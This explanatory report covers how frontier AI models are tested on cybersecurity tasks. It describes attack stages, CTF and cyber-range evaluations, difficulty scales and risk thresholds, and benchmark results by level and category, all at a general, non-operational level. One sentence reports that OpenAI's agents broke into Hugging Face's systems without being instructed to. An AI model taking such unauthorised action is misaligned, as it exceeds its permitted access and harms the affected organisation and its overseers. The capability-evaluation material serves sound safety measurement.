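# Which cybersecurity tasks frontier AI models can perform, and where their limit lies

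## What a cyber task is and how AI models are tested on one

Cybersecurity is the protection of computer systems against people who want to read, alter or disable them without permission. A cyber task is the work of breaking into a system, examining it for weaknesses, or defending it. Since about 2023, AI developers and government institutes have measured how much of this work frontier AI models can do. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. The results matter to both attackers and defenders, because anyone who can find a weakness in a program can then exploit or repair it.

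### A small website with a known flaw

Suppose a village library has a website where visitors search the catalogue and staff log in to see members' names and loans. The site runs on a free publishing program, and some versions of that program let visitors open staff-only pages without logging in. The program's maintainers announced the flaw in the spring and released a corrected version, but the library never installed it.

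The flaw is called a vulnerability. In *Vulnerability*, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US organisation that handles reports of software flaws, defines the term as any conditions or behaviours that let someone violate a security policy, even an unstated one. The cause can be a programming mistake, a careless setting, a design decision or an unexpected interaction between two systems. CERT/CC defines an exploit as software that takes advantage of a vulnerability to achieve some effect, even if only to prove that the flaw exists. Practitioners also use the word for a working method that needs no new code.

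The library's flaw is public, and a patch (a correction to the software) is available. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maintainers do not know about, so no patch exists. *Zero day attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, also defines such an attack as one that exploits a previously unknown flaw. The difference is large for an AI model because it must discover a zero-day before it can exploit it, while a known flaw may come with a public description and sometimes a public exploit.

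### The stages of an attack

An intruder may only want to read the loans page, but more often the break-in is one step in a longer sequence, which security specialists call the attack chain. It begins with reconnaissance, in which the intruder learns which program the library uses and which version. The intruder then gains initial access, through the flaw or perhaps with a password that a staff member gave away in reply to a fraudulent email. An intruder who has come in as an ordinary user next tries to gain administrator privileges. After that comes lateral movement, in which the intruder moves from the web server to other machines, such as the office computer that holds addresses and payment details. Finally, the intruder carries out the goal of the attack, such as copying the data out or locking it and demanding a ransom.

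Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in the Google DeepMind paper *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, divide the chain differently, using seven stages set out by the defence company Lockheed Martin: reconnaissance, weaponisation, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. They focus on bottlenecks, the stages where attackers usually struggle and defenders have the best chance of stopping them. They argue that AI changes the danger most when it makes one of these stages easier, because the difficulty has kept less skilled attackers out. They also found that existing tests concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities and often neglected how an attacker avoids detection or keeps access once inside.

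A model may do well on each stage of an attack separately and still seldom finish the whole attack, because each added stage is another chance to fail. If an agent had an 80% chance of completing each of five stages, and the failures were independent, it would complete all five only about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Real agents can improve their odds by retrying a failed step, but a clumsy attempt can also crash the target or raise an alarm.

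### Categories of task

Test designers usually sort tasks by the technique that a solver needs. Much of the vocabulary comes from hacking competitions:

- Web exploitation: using weaknesses in websites and the services behind them. The library's flaw belongs here.
- Cryptography: recovering protected information where someone has chosen a weak cipher or used a good one badly.
- Reverse engineering: working out what a program does from its compiled form, without the source code that its programmers wrote.
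- Binary exploitation: making a compiled program do something its makers did not intend, typically through an error in how it handles memory.
- Vulnerability research: looking for flaws that nobody has yet reported.
- Network operations: mapping a group of connected machines, obtaining access to them and moving between them.

Tasks with the same label can differ a lot. Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, a taxonomy from a company that tests frontier models, separates a capability (what someone is able to do) from a domain (where they do it). Reconnaissance from outside the library, using public pages, has a similar purpose to reconnaissance by someone who already controls a staff computer, but little else in common with it. A good score in one setting is therefore weak evidence of ability in the other.

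Irregular also lists skills that the competition headings tend to leave out, such as staying hidden, tricking people into giving up access, and recognising which known flaws a system has. It separately classes breaking a standard cipher such as AES as a "cyber-strength", meaning an exceptional advantage far beyond what a cryptography exercise requires. Irregular leaves planning and orchestration out of the taxonomy because they are not specific to cybersecurity, but it observes that weakness in them commonly holds AI systems back. They matter most when a task has many steps.

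Defenders use many of the same skills. In code review, they search for vulnerabilities in order to fix them. A configuration check looks for the outdated versions, default passwords and needlessly open services that an intruder's reconnaissance would find. In alert triage, an analyst sorts warnings from monitoring software into false alarms and possible intrusions. To patch a vulnerability, defenders write a fix, test it and install it. At the library, a configuration check would have found the old version, and installing the existing patch would have fixed the vulnerability.

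On larger systems the last step can be slow, because administrators must make sure a patch does not interrupt the service. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of research on AI risks, gives the example of Heartbleed, a widespread vulnerability that left systems exposed for weeks after a patch was available. An AI model that writes good patches shortens only part of that delay.

### How a test works

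To test a model on the library's site, an evaluator builds a copy on an isolated machine, leaves the flaw in place and puts a random string of characters on the staff page. The model is given the site's address and told to recover the string. This kind of test is called a capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF, and the string is the flag. People already used the format for training and competition. Nobody can plausibly guess the string, so a model that produces it has almost certainly reached the staff page, and a program can mark the answer.

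A language model on its own only produces text. To attempt the challenge, it has to run as an agent, acting in a loop with tools. Software called the scaffold supplies the loop and the tools. The scaffold passes the task to the model, which replies with a command. The scaffold then runs the command and returns the result, and the model chooses what to do next. The loop ends when the model submits the correct flag, gives up or uses up its token budget. This budget limits how much text the model may process or produce in one attempt, measured in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

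The scaffold and the budget can both change the test result. An agent with more tokens can follow more leads, and one with a suitable analysis tool can skip work it would otherwise have to do itself. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside groups have reportedly used scaffolding to draw greater cyber capabilities from some models than pre-release testing had measured. A model that fails a test may therefore succeed with a better scaffold or a larger budget.

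A model's score also depends on how successes are counted. Rodriguez and colleagues gave an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 new challenges. The model solved 12 of them, or 24%, but only 209 of its 1,270 attempts succeeded, or 16%. The 24% shows how many challenges the model could solve at all, while the 16% shows how reliable it was. The 24% may be more relevant when an attacker can retry without penalty, but reliability matters more when a failed attempt alerts the defender. The model is long out of date, but any score is ambiguous in the same way if the counting method isn't given.

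Most CTFs test one skill or a short series of skills. To test a longer attack, evaluators use a cyber range, which NIST's *Cyber Ranges* describes as an interactive simulation of an organisation's network, systems, tools and applications, with a simulated internet around it. A range for the library would contain the web server, the staff computers and the office machine with the payment details, and the agent would have to find its own way from the web server to the office machine. NIST describes ranges as places for people to practise and for companies to test products safely, and their isolation also makes them suitable for testing AI agents.

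Some studies don't measure what a model can do alone. Knowledge benchmarks test what a model knows by asking it questions, without giving it a system to break into. Uplift studies compare how well people do a task with AI to how well they do it with the tools they had before.

None of these tests directly measures the danger to a real organisation. The *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out how to reason from test results to that danger. It begins with a risk model, for instance that AI lets a technical non-expert work as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice when looking for vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The evaluator then chooses proxy tasks that require the same skills, such as a suite of CTFs, and runs the model on them. If the model does poorly and the developer wants to argue that it is therefore safe, the developer must defend the claims that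 the proxies resemble the real work closely enough and that the test was adequate to reveal the model's abilities.

A model's test score can overstate or understate its ability. Public challenges often have published solutions, and if those were in the model's training data, its score will be too high. The *International AI Safety Report* points out that benchmarks usually record a near miss as a failure, even though a person with moderate experience could have completed the attack from there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that results from tests in which a model can read the source code do not reliably carry over to targets whose code an attacker cannot see.

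### The statements of 2025 and 2026

The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which the UK government published on 29 January 2025, described AI as capable of cyber tasks of low and medium complexity. According to the government's page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), 100 AI experts wrote it, including nominees of 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair. In the interim edition of May 2024, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the experts judged that AI could complete basic challenges, such as hacking a highly insecure website, but apparently not multi-step tasks that needed longer planning.

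In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* revised the experts' earlier assessment, stating that current systems had shown "capabilities in low- and medium-complexity cybersecurity tasks". The chapter gives no scale for "low" and "medium", whereas the UK AI Security Institute grades tasks by years of human experience. The closest match in the chapter's evidence is the finding that models with better tools and step-by-step reasoning could solve CTF challenges of easy and medium difficulty.

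That evidence was uneven. On DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest in finding and fixing software flaws, OpenAI's o1 detected 79% of the vulnerabilities, compared with 21% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. On Cybench, a set of professional-level CTF challenges, the best score had risen only from 10% to 17.5%. Models without guidance solved no challenge that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes, so "medium complexity" somewhat overstated what a model could do unaided at the time. No published system had carried out a real intrusion by itself.

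The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, followed in February 2026. By then one AI system had placed in the top 3% in picoCTF, a high-school-level competition, but had solved nothing in the professional PlaidCTF. The experts' main reservation was that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences". In the research behind that judgement, agents issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had already done and failed to recover from simple errors unless a person stepped in. The experts also described one intrusion in which, according to an AI developer, a model had done 80–90% of the work while people made the critical decisions. They knew of no attack that AI had carried out from start to finish on its own.

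Both statements describe the evidence available at the time, but neither describes AI at the end of 2026. Models have since completed attacks on entire simulated networks. Outside the test environment, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI repository Hugging Face in July 2026 without being instructed to, the Hindustan Times reported in *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* listed harder cyber evaluations that keep pace with frontier systems as one of its priorities.

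## How the difficulty of a cyber task is graded

Evaluators have no common unit for the difficulty of a cyber task. Some grade it by the experience a person would need, and others by the time an expert would take. Challenge designers often judge difficulty directly, and AI developers set risk thresholds that describe a model's abilities instead of a single task. The same task can therefore be "medium" in one publication and "hard" in another.

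### Years of experience

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that has tested frontier models since 2023, grades a task by the kind of person who could complete it. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) set out the scale when the institute and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 before release. It has four levels in practical use:

- Technical non-expert: someone with a technical background, such as a software engineer, but little or no knowledge of cybersecurity.
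- Apprentice: someone with one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity.
- Practitioner: someone with three to ten years.
- Expert: a veteran with deep knowledge of several areas, which UK AISI's later publications put at ten years or more.

The full scale has two levels above expert, one for moderately resourced nation states and one for well-resourced ones. UK AISI had no tasks at either level, because an automated test can hardly reproduce the sophistication and resources of such attackers. Even a model that completes every expert-level task has therefore not been tested on the harder attacks that states can mount.

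The amount of experience that defines the apprentice level has varied. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) puts it at less than one year, while UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in mid-2026, returns to roughly one to three years. It is therefore safer to compare by the name of the level than by the number of years.

For the o1 test, the person who created or adapted a task proposed a rating, and a researcher at the institute then adjusted the ratings to make them consistent across the suite. Fifteen of the 47 tasks came from a public competition, so the reviewers could also consider how human competitors had done. They rated each task separately for every skill it tested. One sample task needed apprentice-level skill to find the vulnerability, but only non-expert skill to plan and carry out the attack. The label "apprentice-level"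 therefore summarizes a set of ratings, and a failed attempt does not by itself show which skill the model lacked. US AISI and UK AISI also cautioned that the tasks might not resemble what people at each level do in their work.

Few tasks are at the top of the scale. The o1 test had only two at expert level. By mid-2026 UK AISI had 96 tasks and used 70 of them to compare models over time: 18 at non-expert level, 25 at apprentice, 19 at practitioner and 8 at expert. Each expert task therefore accounts for 12.5 percentage points of the expert-level score.

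### Completion time

Human completion time gives a finer scale of difficulty than four levels. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* assigns a time to each of the institute's self-contained tasks. The institute timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest, so some times may be far off. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, the longest about 12, and few people have been timed on those six.

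The time a task takes and the experience it requires are different measures of difficulty. A beginner could need days to check the settings of several hundred machines, though the work requires little skill, while an expert might recognise a subtle flaw in minutes because she has seen one like it before.

Cybench grades its 40 challenges, taken from four competitions, by first-solve time, which is the time that passed in the original competition before any team solved the challenge. These times range from 2 minutes to 1,494 minutes, or almost 25 hours. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) described such data as effectively a free human baseline, since many people have already attempted the challenges.

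A long first-solve time does not always mean a hard challenge. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* points out that a team may start with another challenge worth more points, or work at different hours because of its time zone. The team may also spend part of the time waiting for a long calculation to finish. But the measure records the fastest of many teams, so it can also understate how long a typical expert would need. Comparisons across competitions are even less reliable, because the teams differ in size and skill. For one of the four competitions in Cybench, only the top eight teams counted.

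### Designers' labels

A designer who knows the solution can label a challenge easy, medium or hard before anyone attempts it. The training platform Hack The Box sorts its exercises by such labels, and some competitions express the designer's judgement as points. Grading this way takes little effort, but designers can mean different things by "medium".

Irregular's scoring system, SOLVE, is meant to make judgements of difficulty more consistent. An evaluator answers set questions about a challenge, and formulas turn the answers into four scores from 0 to 10, for the difficulty of reading the code, finding the vulnerability and developing the exploit, and for the specialist knowledge required. A variation of the smooth maximum function then combines these into a total close to the highest score.

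Suppose the exploit scores 8 and the other three components score 2. The average would be 3.5, which sounds easy, but a solver who can't develop the exploit will never finish. SOLVE gives a total near 8 instead. Irregular divides the totals into four bands:

| SOLVE total | Label | Who can usually solve it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0–3.9 | Easy | A newcomer to security research |
| 4.0–6.9 | Medium | An experienced researcher |
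| 7.0–8.9 | Hard | An expert researcher |
| 9.0–10.0 | Expert | A researcher with top skills |

For its tests of AI models, Irregular adds a "strawman" level below easy, which only checks that the system can follow simple orders.

Irregular tested its SOLVE scores against human results by grading 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian competition in which 1,424 teams solved at least one challenge. On logarithmic scales, the scores explained about 83% of the variation in how many teams solved a challenge and 72% of the variation in how long the first solve took. For comparison, each of these human measures explained about 88% of the variation in the other. This is good agreement for a method that doesn't require a competition, but Irregular was testing its own system on only 16 challenges, which it chose itself.

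Evaluators can't use SOLVE to grade the search for a vulnerability that is still undiscovered, because they have to know the vulnerability to judge how hard it is to find. The published version also leaves out simulated network attacks and targets whose code the solver can't read.

### Linked steps and the state of the target

A task made up of easy steps can still be difficult if there are enough of them, so a score based only on the hardest step would understate its difficulty. UK AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and the institute estimates that an expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. In late 2025, Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* described long attack chains as an effective barrier, even though models had become good at many of the individual steps.

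The number of steps alone is a crude measure of difficulty, because the designer decides where one step ends and the next begins. A step might be a single command or the discovery of a new vulnerability. In one of its ranges, UK AISI therefore gave each flag its own difficulty level. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* extends the company's scoring to complete attacks, which can take an expert weeks or months. Irregular recommends reading the scores for separate capabilities alongside the total, because two attacks with similar totals can require very different skills.

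Difficulty also depends on how well the target is protected, as well as on whether its flaw is already known. A hardened system is one whose owner has closed unnecessary openings and added protections that block common exploits. The same flaw can be harder to exploit when the program was compiled with such protections, or when it runs under an account with few rights and the intruder still has to gain administrator privileges.

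A task's difficulty also depends on whether anyone is defending the system. Ghanem observed that CTFs rarely model defensive monitoring, although an agent's ability to avoid detection was probably the first thing he would want to check. In mid-2026, UK AISI said that its ranges still lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts. The 20-hour estimate for "The Last Ones" therefore applies to an attack that nobody resists. Evaluators have no agreed scale for hardening or defence, so they have to describe these conditions alongside the grade.

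### Developers' risk thresholds

AI developers use thresholds to decide when a model needs further assessment or stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, says in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that developers must also weigh the benefits to defenders.

OpenAI has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, while a Critical capability could introduce unprecedented ones. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches High must have sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

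In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. The framework's wording, which The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level* reproduces, names two ways of doing so:

- The model automates complete cyber operations against "reasonably hardened targets".
- The model automates the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities", which in plain terms are flaws of use in a real operation.

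OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the two conditions for Critical, either of which is enough:

- Zero-day exploits: the model can find zero-days and develop working exploits for them. The exploits must cover all severity levels and work in many hardened, real-world critical systems. The model must do this without human intervention.
- Novel attacks: given only a high-level goal, the model can devise a new attack strategy and carry it out from beginning to end against hardened targets.

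A model could meet the zero-day condition by developing exploits alone, without breaking into an organisation. It could meet the attack condition without a zero-day if its strategy were new in another way, such as in how the attacker controls the compromised machines.

High and Critical differ mainly in breadth, novelty and independence. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes High as including models that can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems. Critical requires such exploits across many hardened critical systems, developed without human help. Assisting people with a complex intrusion can also count towards High, but the attack condition for Critical requires the model to plan and carry out the attack itself.

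The definitions don't quantify "many" or "hardened", so OpenAI must use judgement to apply them. It rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, and in September 2026 it judged that its model Astra had reached Critical. The definitions may change. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework.

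### Low, medium and high complexity

Because the *International AI Safety Report* gave no scale for its terms, low, medium and high complexity have the following meanings from here on:

- Low complexity covers tasks that UK AISI assigns to technical non-experts and apprentices.
- Medium complexity covers tasks at practitioner level.
- High complexity covers expert-level tasks and attacks that chain many steps, even if none of the steps needs an expert.

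This mapping is a convention, and other boundaries would also be reasonable. Its main advantage is that UK AISI has tested successive models on the same four levels, so readers can follow the limit over several years. Long attacks need their own rule because the four levels were designed for shorter tasks. "Many steps" has no exact boundary, but the 32 steps of "The Last Ones" clearly qualify, and the three or four steps of a short CTF do not.

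### One task under every scheme

Suppose the village library replaces its old website with a program that a volunteer wrote. The volunteer invented his own method of protecting staff logins, and it has a mathematical weakness that nobody has noticed. An agent receives the site's address and the program's source code. It has to find the weakness, use it to log in as a staff member, find a password left in a note, and open the office computer where the flag is stored.

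The grades below are as invented as the task, but each follows the rules of its scheme.

| Scheme | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Years of experience | Practitioner | Finding the weakness needs a practitioner, while the later steps need only a non-expert |
| Expert's time | 40 minutes | A specialist recognises this kind of weakness quickly |
| First-solve time | 5 hours | The strongest teams began with challenges worth more points |
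| SOLVE | About 8, hard | Code 2, discovery 5, exploit 4, specialist knowledge 8 |
| Linked steps | 4 | Each step depends on the one before |
| State of the target | Unknown flaw, not hardened, not defended | The volunteer doesn't know about the flaw and nobody monitors the site |
| OpenAI's thresholds | Neither reached on this evidence | The target is a single, poorly protected website |

The task has medium complexity by the convention above, but its SOLVE label could support a grade of high, because "hard" means that a task usually takes an expert. The grades differ because the main obstacle is mathematics. A scale based on years in the profession works poorly for such tasks, since a mathematician with little cybersecurity experience might solve this one when a practitioner with eight years in network security might not.

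The two times for the same task differ by a factor of more than seven. If a model solved it, the task could appear in one headline as a 40-minute task and in another as a five-hour task.

The flaw counts as a zero-day because the program's only maintainer doesn't know about it, but finding one in a volunteer's untested code is a much smaller achievement than finding one in a widely used browser. Now suppose the library hires a company that blocks suspicious visitors. The task becomes harder, because an agent that makes a few clumsy attempts may lose access before it can log in. The code, the flaw and the SOLVE score stay the same, so only the description of the target reflects the added difficulty.

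### Whether human difficulty predicts machine difficulty

Most of these schemes grade a task by how hard it is for people, but different tasks may be hard for a model. UK AISI notes that AI struggles with some tasks that humans do quickly, and easily completes others that humans find hard. Irregular says of SOLVE that it is unclear, even in theory, whether difficulty for people and difficulty for models are alike, and it expects that the two may diverge significantly in future.

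The results of the o1 test show how far a human measure can be trusted. US AISI gave o1 and four other models ten attempts at each of the 40 Cybench challenges. All these models are now old, but the pattern is informative:

| First-solve time | Challenges | Solved at least once by any of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| 11 minutes or less | 11 | 11 |
| 20 to 75 minutes | 13 | 7 |
| 78 minutes or more | 16 | 0 |

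First-solve time, which is how long the first human team took to solve a challenge, predicted the models' success well for the shortest and longest times but poorly between 20 and 75 minutes. No model solved a cryptography challenge with a first-solve time of 29 minutes, yet o1 solved a 42-minute cryptography challenge in all ten attempts. One model also solved a 75-minute binary exploitation challenge every time, while the best result on a 9-minute web challenge was four successes in ten attempts.

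These exceptions do not prove that models and people find different things hard. The 29-minute challenge might have been the harder one for people too, if more teams started with it. Published solutions could also have helped the models with some challenges more than others. Timing individual experts under controlled conditions would give better evidence, which is why US AISI and UK AISI recommended collecting more of these timings.

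Some tasks are plausibly harder for people than for models, and others the reverse. A person may need hours to read a large program that a model can process in minutes. Other work is tedious for people but not intellectually demanding, such as exploring a network full of false leads while keeping track of what has already failed. Ghanem noted that competitions tend to leave out such work because players would find it boring, although agents may get stuck on it. If so, difficulty ratings from competitions will be least reliable for the long attacks that matter most to defenders.

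UK AISI keeps using human measures because human completion times let it measure AI autonomy and track trends, and because it considers timings of real people more objective than the alternatives. If a task were instead graded as hard when few models could solve it, the grade would change with every new generation of models, and saying that models had begun to solve hard tasks would mean little.

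Human measures also suit governments, which want to know whether a model lets more people carry out a task. Few people can do a task that normally requires ten years of experience, so a model that can do it makes the ability available to many more. This matters even if the task was easy for the model for reasons unrelated to expertise.

The objection is strongest against predictions about individual tasks. Across a large set of tasks, success usually falls as the graded difficulty rises, which Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes as typical. But a model that completes most practitioner-level tasks may still fail a particular apprentice-level one, so an organisation can't conclude from the level alone that a model can't carry out a given attack.

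## Results on self-contained challenges, by level and by category

In spring 2026, the best AI models solved nearly all of UK AISI's low- and medium-complexity challenges and succeeded in about 70% of their attempts at its expert-level ones. Results vary much more on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level challenges, where scores from a single summer range from 9.4% to 94.1%. One of the newest models had the lowest score. Differences in test conditions explain much of the spread.

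### Success rates by level

UK AISI's longest series of results is for apprentice-level tasks. Models completed them in fewer than 9% of attempts in late 2023 and just over 10% in early 2024. By late 2025, UK AISI reported an average of 50% for the best models. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task, which no model could do before April of that year, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

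Every current frontier model has fully solved the basic tasks since at least February 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, so these tasks no longer separate the leading models. "Basic" apparently means the non-expert and apprentice levels, which UK AISI plots separately from the other two. The rise from 50% to 100% within months may look steeper than it was, because UK AISI was also adding tasks to its suite.

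By spring 2026 the suite contained 95 tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* lists the skills they test as reverse engineering, web exploitation, cryptography, vulnerability research and exploitation. UK AISI built the more advanced tasks with two security companies, Irregular and Crystal Peak Security. These tasks include writing exploits for several kinds of memory error, attacking cryptography and unpacking malware with disguised code.

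In its April 2026 comparison, UK AISI gave recent models five attempts at each task, with a budget per attempt of 2.5 million tokens at the two lower levels and 50 million at the practitioner and expert levels. The token budget for the 2026 practitioner-level results was therefore 20 times as large as the budget for the apprentice-level results of 2023 to 2025. Some of the apparent progress from one level to the next may come from the extra tokens.

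At practitioner level, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 99% of attempts. The expert-level rates that The Decoder reported for four models were lower:

| Model | Developer | Success at expert level | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 71.4% | ±9 points |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 68.6% | ±9 points |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 52.4% | ±10 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 48.6% | ±10 points |

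The margins of error are estimates from the percentages. All four percentages fit a total of 105 attempts, which would mean 21 expert tasks with five attempts each. If so, GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times and Mythos Preview 72 times, a difference well within the margin of error. The estimates treat every attempt as independent, but attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the table understates the uncertainty about how these models would do on new expert tasks.

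UK AISI had earlier reported a score of 73% for Mythos Preview. That score differs from the later one by more than the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so the order of the top two is weak evidence of which is better. Their lead of at least 16 points over GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 is more likely to reflect a real difference.

Irregular saw a similar rise on its short Atomic Tasks, each of which tests one basic skill, such as analysing a cipher or a network protocol. Success on the easy and medium tasks grew steadily over the 18 months to late 2025. The hard tasks require combining several vulnerabilities, working out an undocumented protocol or finding the weakness in an unfamiliar cryptographic design. Models scored near zero on these until mid-2025, then reached roughly 60% by late autumn. Irregular averaged the results of the most capable models of each period, which ran with different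 scaffolds, so the rise reflects better tools as well as better models. Irregular also helped to build UK AISI's advanced tasks, so the two sets of results aren't fully independent.

The best score on Cybench rose similarly, from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, though most models stayed below 25% until the end of 2024. *Beyond Success Rate* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of the benchmark's hard variant, at a cost of $1.16 per solved challenge. Cybench is therefore close to saturation, where a test no longer distinguishes between the best models.

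### Results by category

Most published results by category come from public competition challenges. The largest commonly used set, NYU CTF Bench, has 200 challenges from the qualifying and final rounds of CSAW, a student competition, between 2017 and 2023. About half are cryptography or reverse engineering, so a model's overall score depends heavily on those two categories. Web exploitation and forensics together make up less than a fifth. *CyberEvolver* (2026) calculates that GPT-4 solved 10 of the 200 challenges, or 5%, when the benchmark first appeared.

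In April 2026, *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* compared ten frontier models from seven companies on all 200 challenges. Claude Opus 4.5 solved the most. Scores depended most on the model and the tools in its environment.

The tasks below are typical of each category, though designers differ on what they call easy or medium. Forensics, which was not in the earlier list of categories, means recovering information from files, disk images or recorded network traffic.

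| Category | An easy task | A medium task |
|---|---|---|
| Web exploitation | Find a page or file that the site's owner forgot to protect | Use one flaw to learn a secret, and that secret to act as an administrator |
| Cryptography | Decode a classical cipher, or a modern one with an obvious mistake in its use | Recognise a mathematical weakness and write a program that uses it |
| Reverse engineering | Work out which password a small program accepts | Do the same for a program whose author has disguised its logic |
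| Binary exploitation | Misuse a memory error in a program without modern protections | Do so with common protections switched on |
| Forensics | Extract a message hidden in an image | Reconstruct a deleted file from a disk image or network recording |

Older results show clear differences between categories. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) compiles results from Cybench, NYU CTF Bench and InterCode, a set of beginner challenges. Models without tools did best on cryptography and forensics, where much of the material is text. They were weaker at binary exploitation and at reverse engineering disguised programs. Scaffolds improved results in every category.

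Web exploitation gained the most from scaffolds, probably because a solver has to send a request, read the reply and adjust the next request. But agents still find some web tasks hard. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) built several agents of increasing complexity and tested them on 30 web challenges covering 14 classes of vulnerability. They also tested Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, which solved 19 of the 30, about as many as the specially designed agents. All the designs struggled with the same classes of vulnerability. A more elaborate scaffold evidently does not remove the obstacle, which may lie in the models or in something the test environments had in common.

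*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* reports that frontier agents in live competitions still struggle with two kinds of flaw common in web applications. One is the race condition, a flaw that appears only when two operations happen at almost the same moment. The other is an error in rules specific to one application. For example, a library's website might let members extend each other's loans even though every page works as its programmer intended. An agent can't recognise such an error from a catalogue of known flaws, because it must understand what the site is supposed to allow.

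Models do well on cryptography challenges when the weakness is a known one, since they only have to recall the method and write a short program. Scaffolds help least when the mathematics is new, and agents still fail to solve such challenges in live competitions. Models have improved here too, though, as the hard tasks on which Irregular saw success rise to about 60% included unfamiliar cryptographic designs.

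In reverse engineering, a model can sometimes solve an easy task just by reading the code. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes one such challenge, where all six models tested worked out the flag in their reasoning without attacking the program. Disguised code makes this harder, because the solver first has to recover the program's real logic.

Binary exploitation requires precise control over a running program, and a small mistake usually crashes it. *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (2025) tested models on CTFTiny, a small set of challenges for comparing agents, and scored the quality of each model's approach as well as its success. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest in binary exploitation and forensics, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did best on web tasks.

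In the same comparison, failed attempts at forensics challenges took a particularly poor approach. A plausible reason is that forensics involves many file types, each of which needs its own tool. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier pattern, because models without tools may still look strong in forensics if the evidence is text.

Milner and colleagues labelled each action in more than 1,400 attempts by current models. They found that the final step of a successful attack was usually to write and run a program that produces the flag, except in web exploitation. Writing programs is one of the things current models do best, which may partly explain why the differences between categories have shrunk.

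Differences between categories have almost disappeared at medium complexity in UK AISI's suite. GPT-5.5 succeeds in 99% of practitioner-level attempts, so no sizeable category can contain many failures. The expert-level rate of 71.4% leaves much more room for uneven results, because it combines all categories and a model could reach it while failing most tasks of one kind.

Models from 2025 did worse when they had to attack and defend at once. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) combined several existing tests with new ones from their company, Alias Robotics. The benchmark's five difficulty levels run from "very easy", for beginners, to "very hard", for elite specialists. Models could solve most of a base set of 23 challenges, rated very easy to medium, and answered about 70% of knowledge questions correctly.

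In attack-and-defence contests, where an agent must exploit its opponents' services, patch its own and keep them running under attack, success fell to between 20% and 40%. This shows that a model can know a great deal about security and still be poor at applying it against an opponent. Success was only 22% on challenges that involved robots, which use specialised software that rarely appears in ordinary competitions. Models have probably seen fewer examples of that software. These results date from October 2025, before GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, so they don't show whether newer models have the same weaknesses.

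### Published solutions in the training data

Testers call a challenge contaminated when its published solutions were in the model's training data. Cutting off internet access stops a model from looking up solutions during the test, but it does not prevent contamination.

*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tried to measure contamination by entering agents in live competitions, whose challenges had no published solutions yet. It used five contests from 2025 and three older models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash). The reported success rate was 14.4% on NYU CTF Bench and 6.3% in the live contests. Contamination may explain the gap, but the two sets of challenges came from different competitions, so the live ones may also have been harder.

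In a second experiment, the researchers kept the challenges the same but told the agents to rely on their own reasoning and not use any prior knowledge of the specific challenge. Across GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the number of solved challenges fell from 49 to 35 out of 360, a relative drop of 29%. This is better evidence of contamination, but it still isn't conclusive. A model can't reliably separate memorized details of a challenge from general security knowledge, and the instruction may have reduced its use of both.

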